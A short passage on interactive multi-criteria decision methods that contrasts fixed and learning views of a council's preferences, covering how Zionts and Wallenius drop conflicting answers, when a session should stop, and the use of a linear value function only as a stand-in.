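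The two views lead to different ways of handling conflicting answers. Zionts and Wallenius delete the oldest answers first. If the council's preferences have been the same all along, this throws away good evidence, because the first answer was as likely to be right as the last. If the council has been learning, the oldest answers are the right ones to drop because they are the least informed. The views also imply different stopping points. If preferences are fixed, the session is over when no better option remains. If the council is learning, it is over when the council understands the alternatives well enough to stand by its choice, and proving that choice optimal for its earlier answers adds little.

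Zionts moved partly away from the first view. In the 2004 paper, he and Kaliszewski call it a strong assumption that a function representing the decision-maker's preferences even exists, and say that watching people decide has shown some theoretical constructs to be unnecessary. They still use a linear function, but as a stand-in that helps the computer pick the next option to show. An analyst who uses it this way can show the council C as well as B and E, and when the council picks C, can reject the linear function rather than the council's answer.
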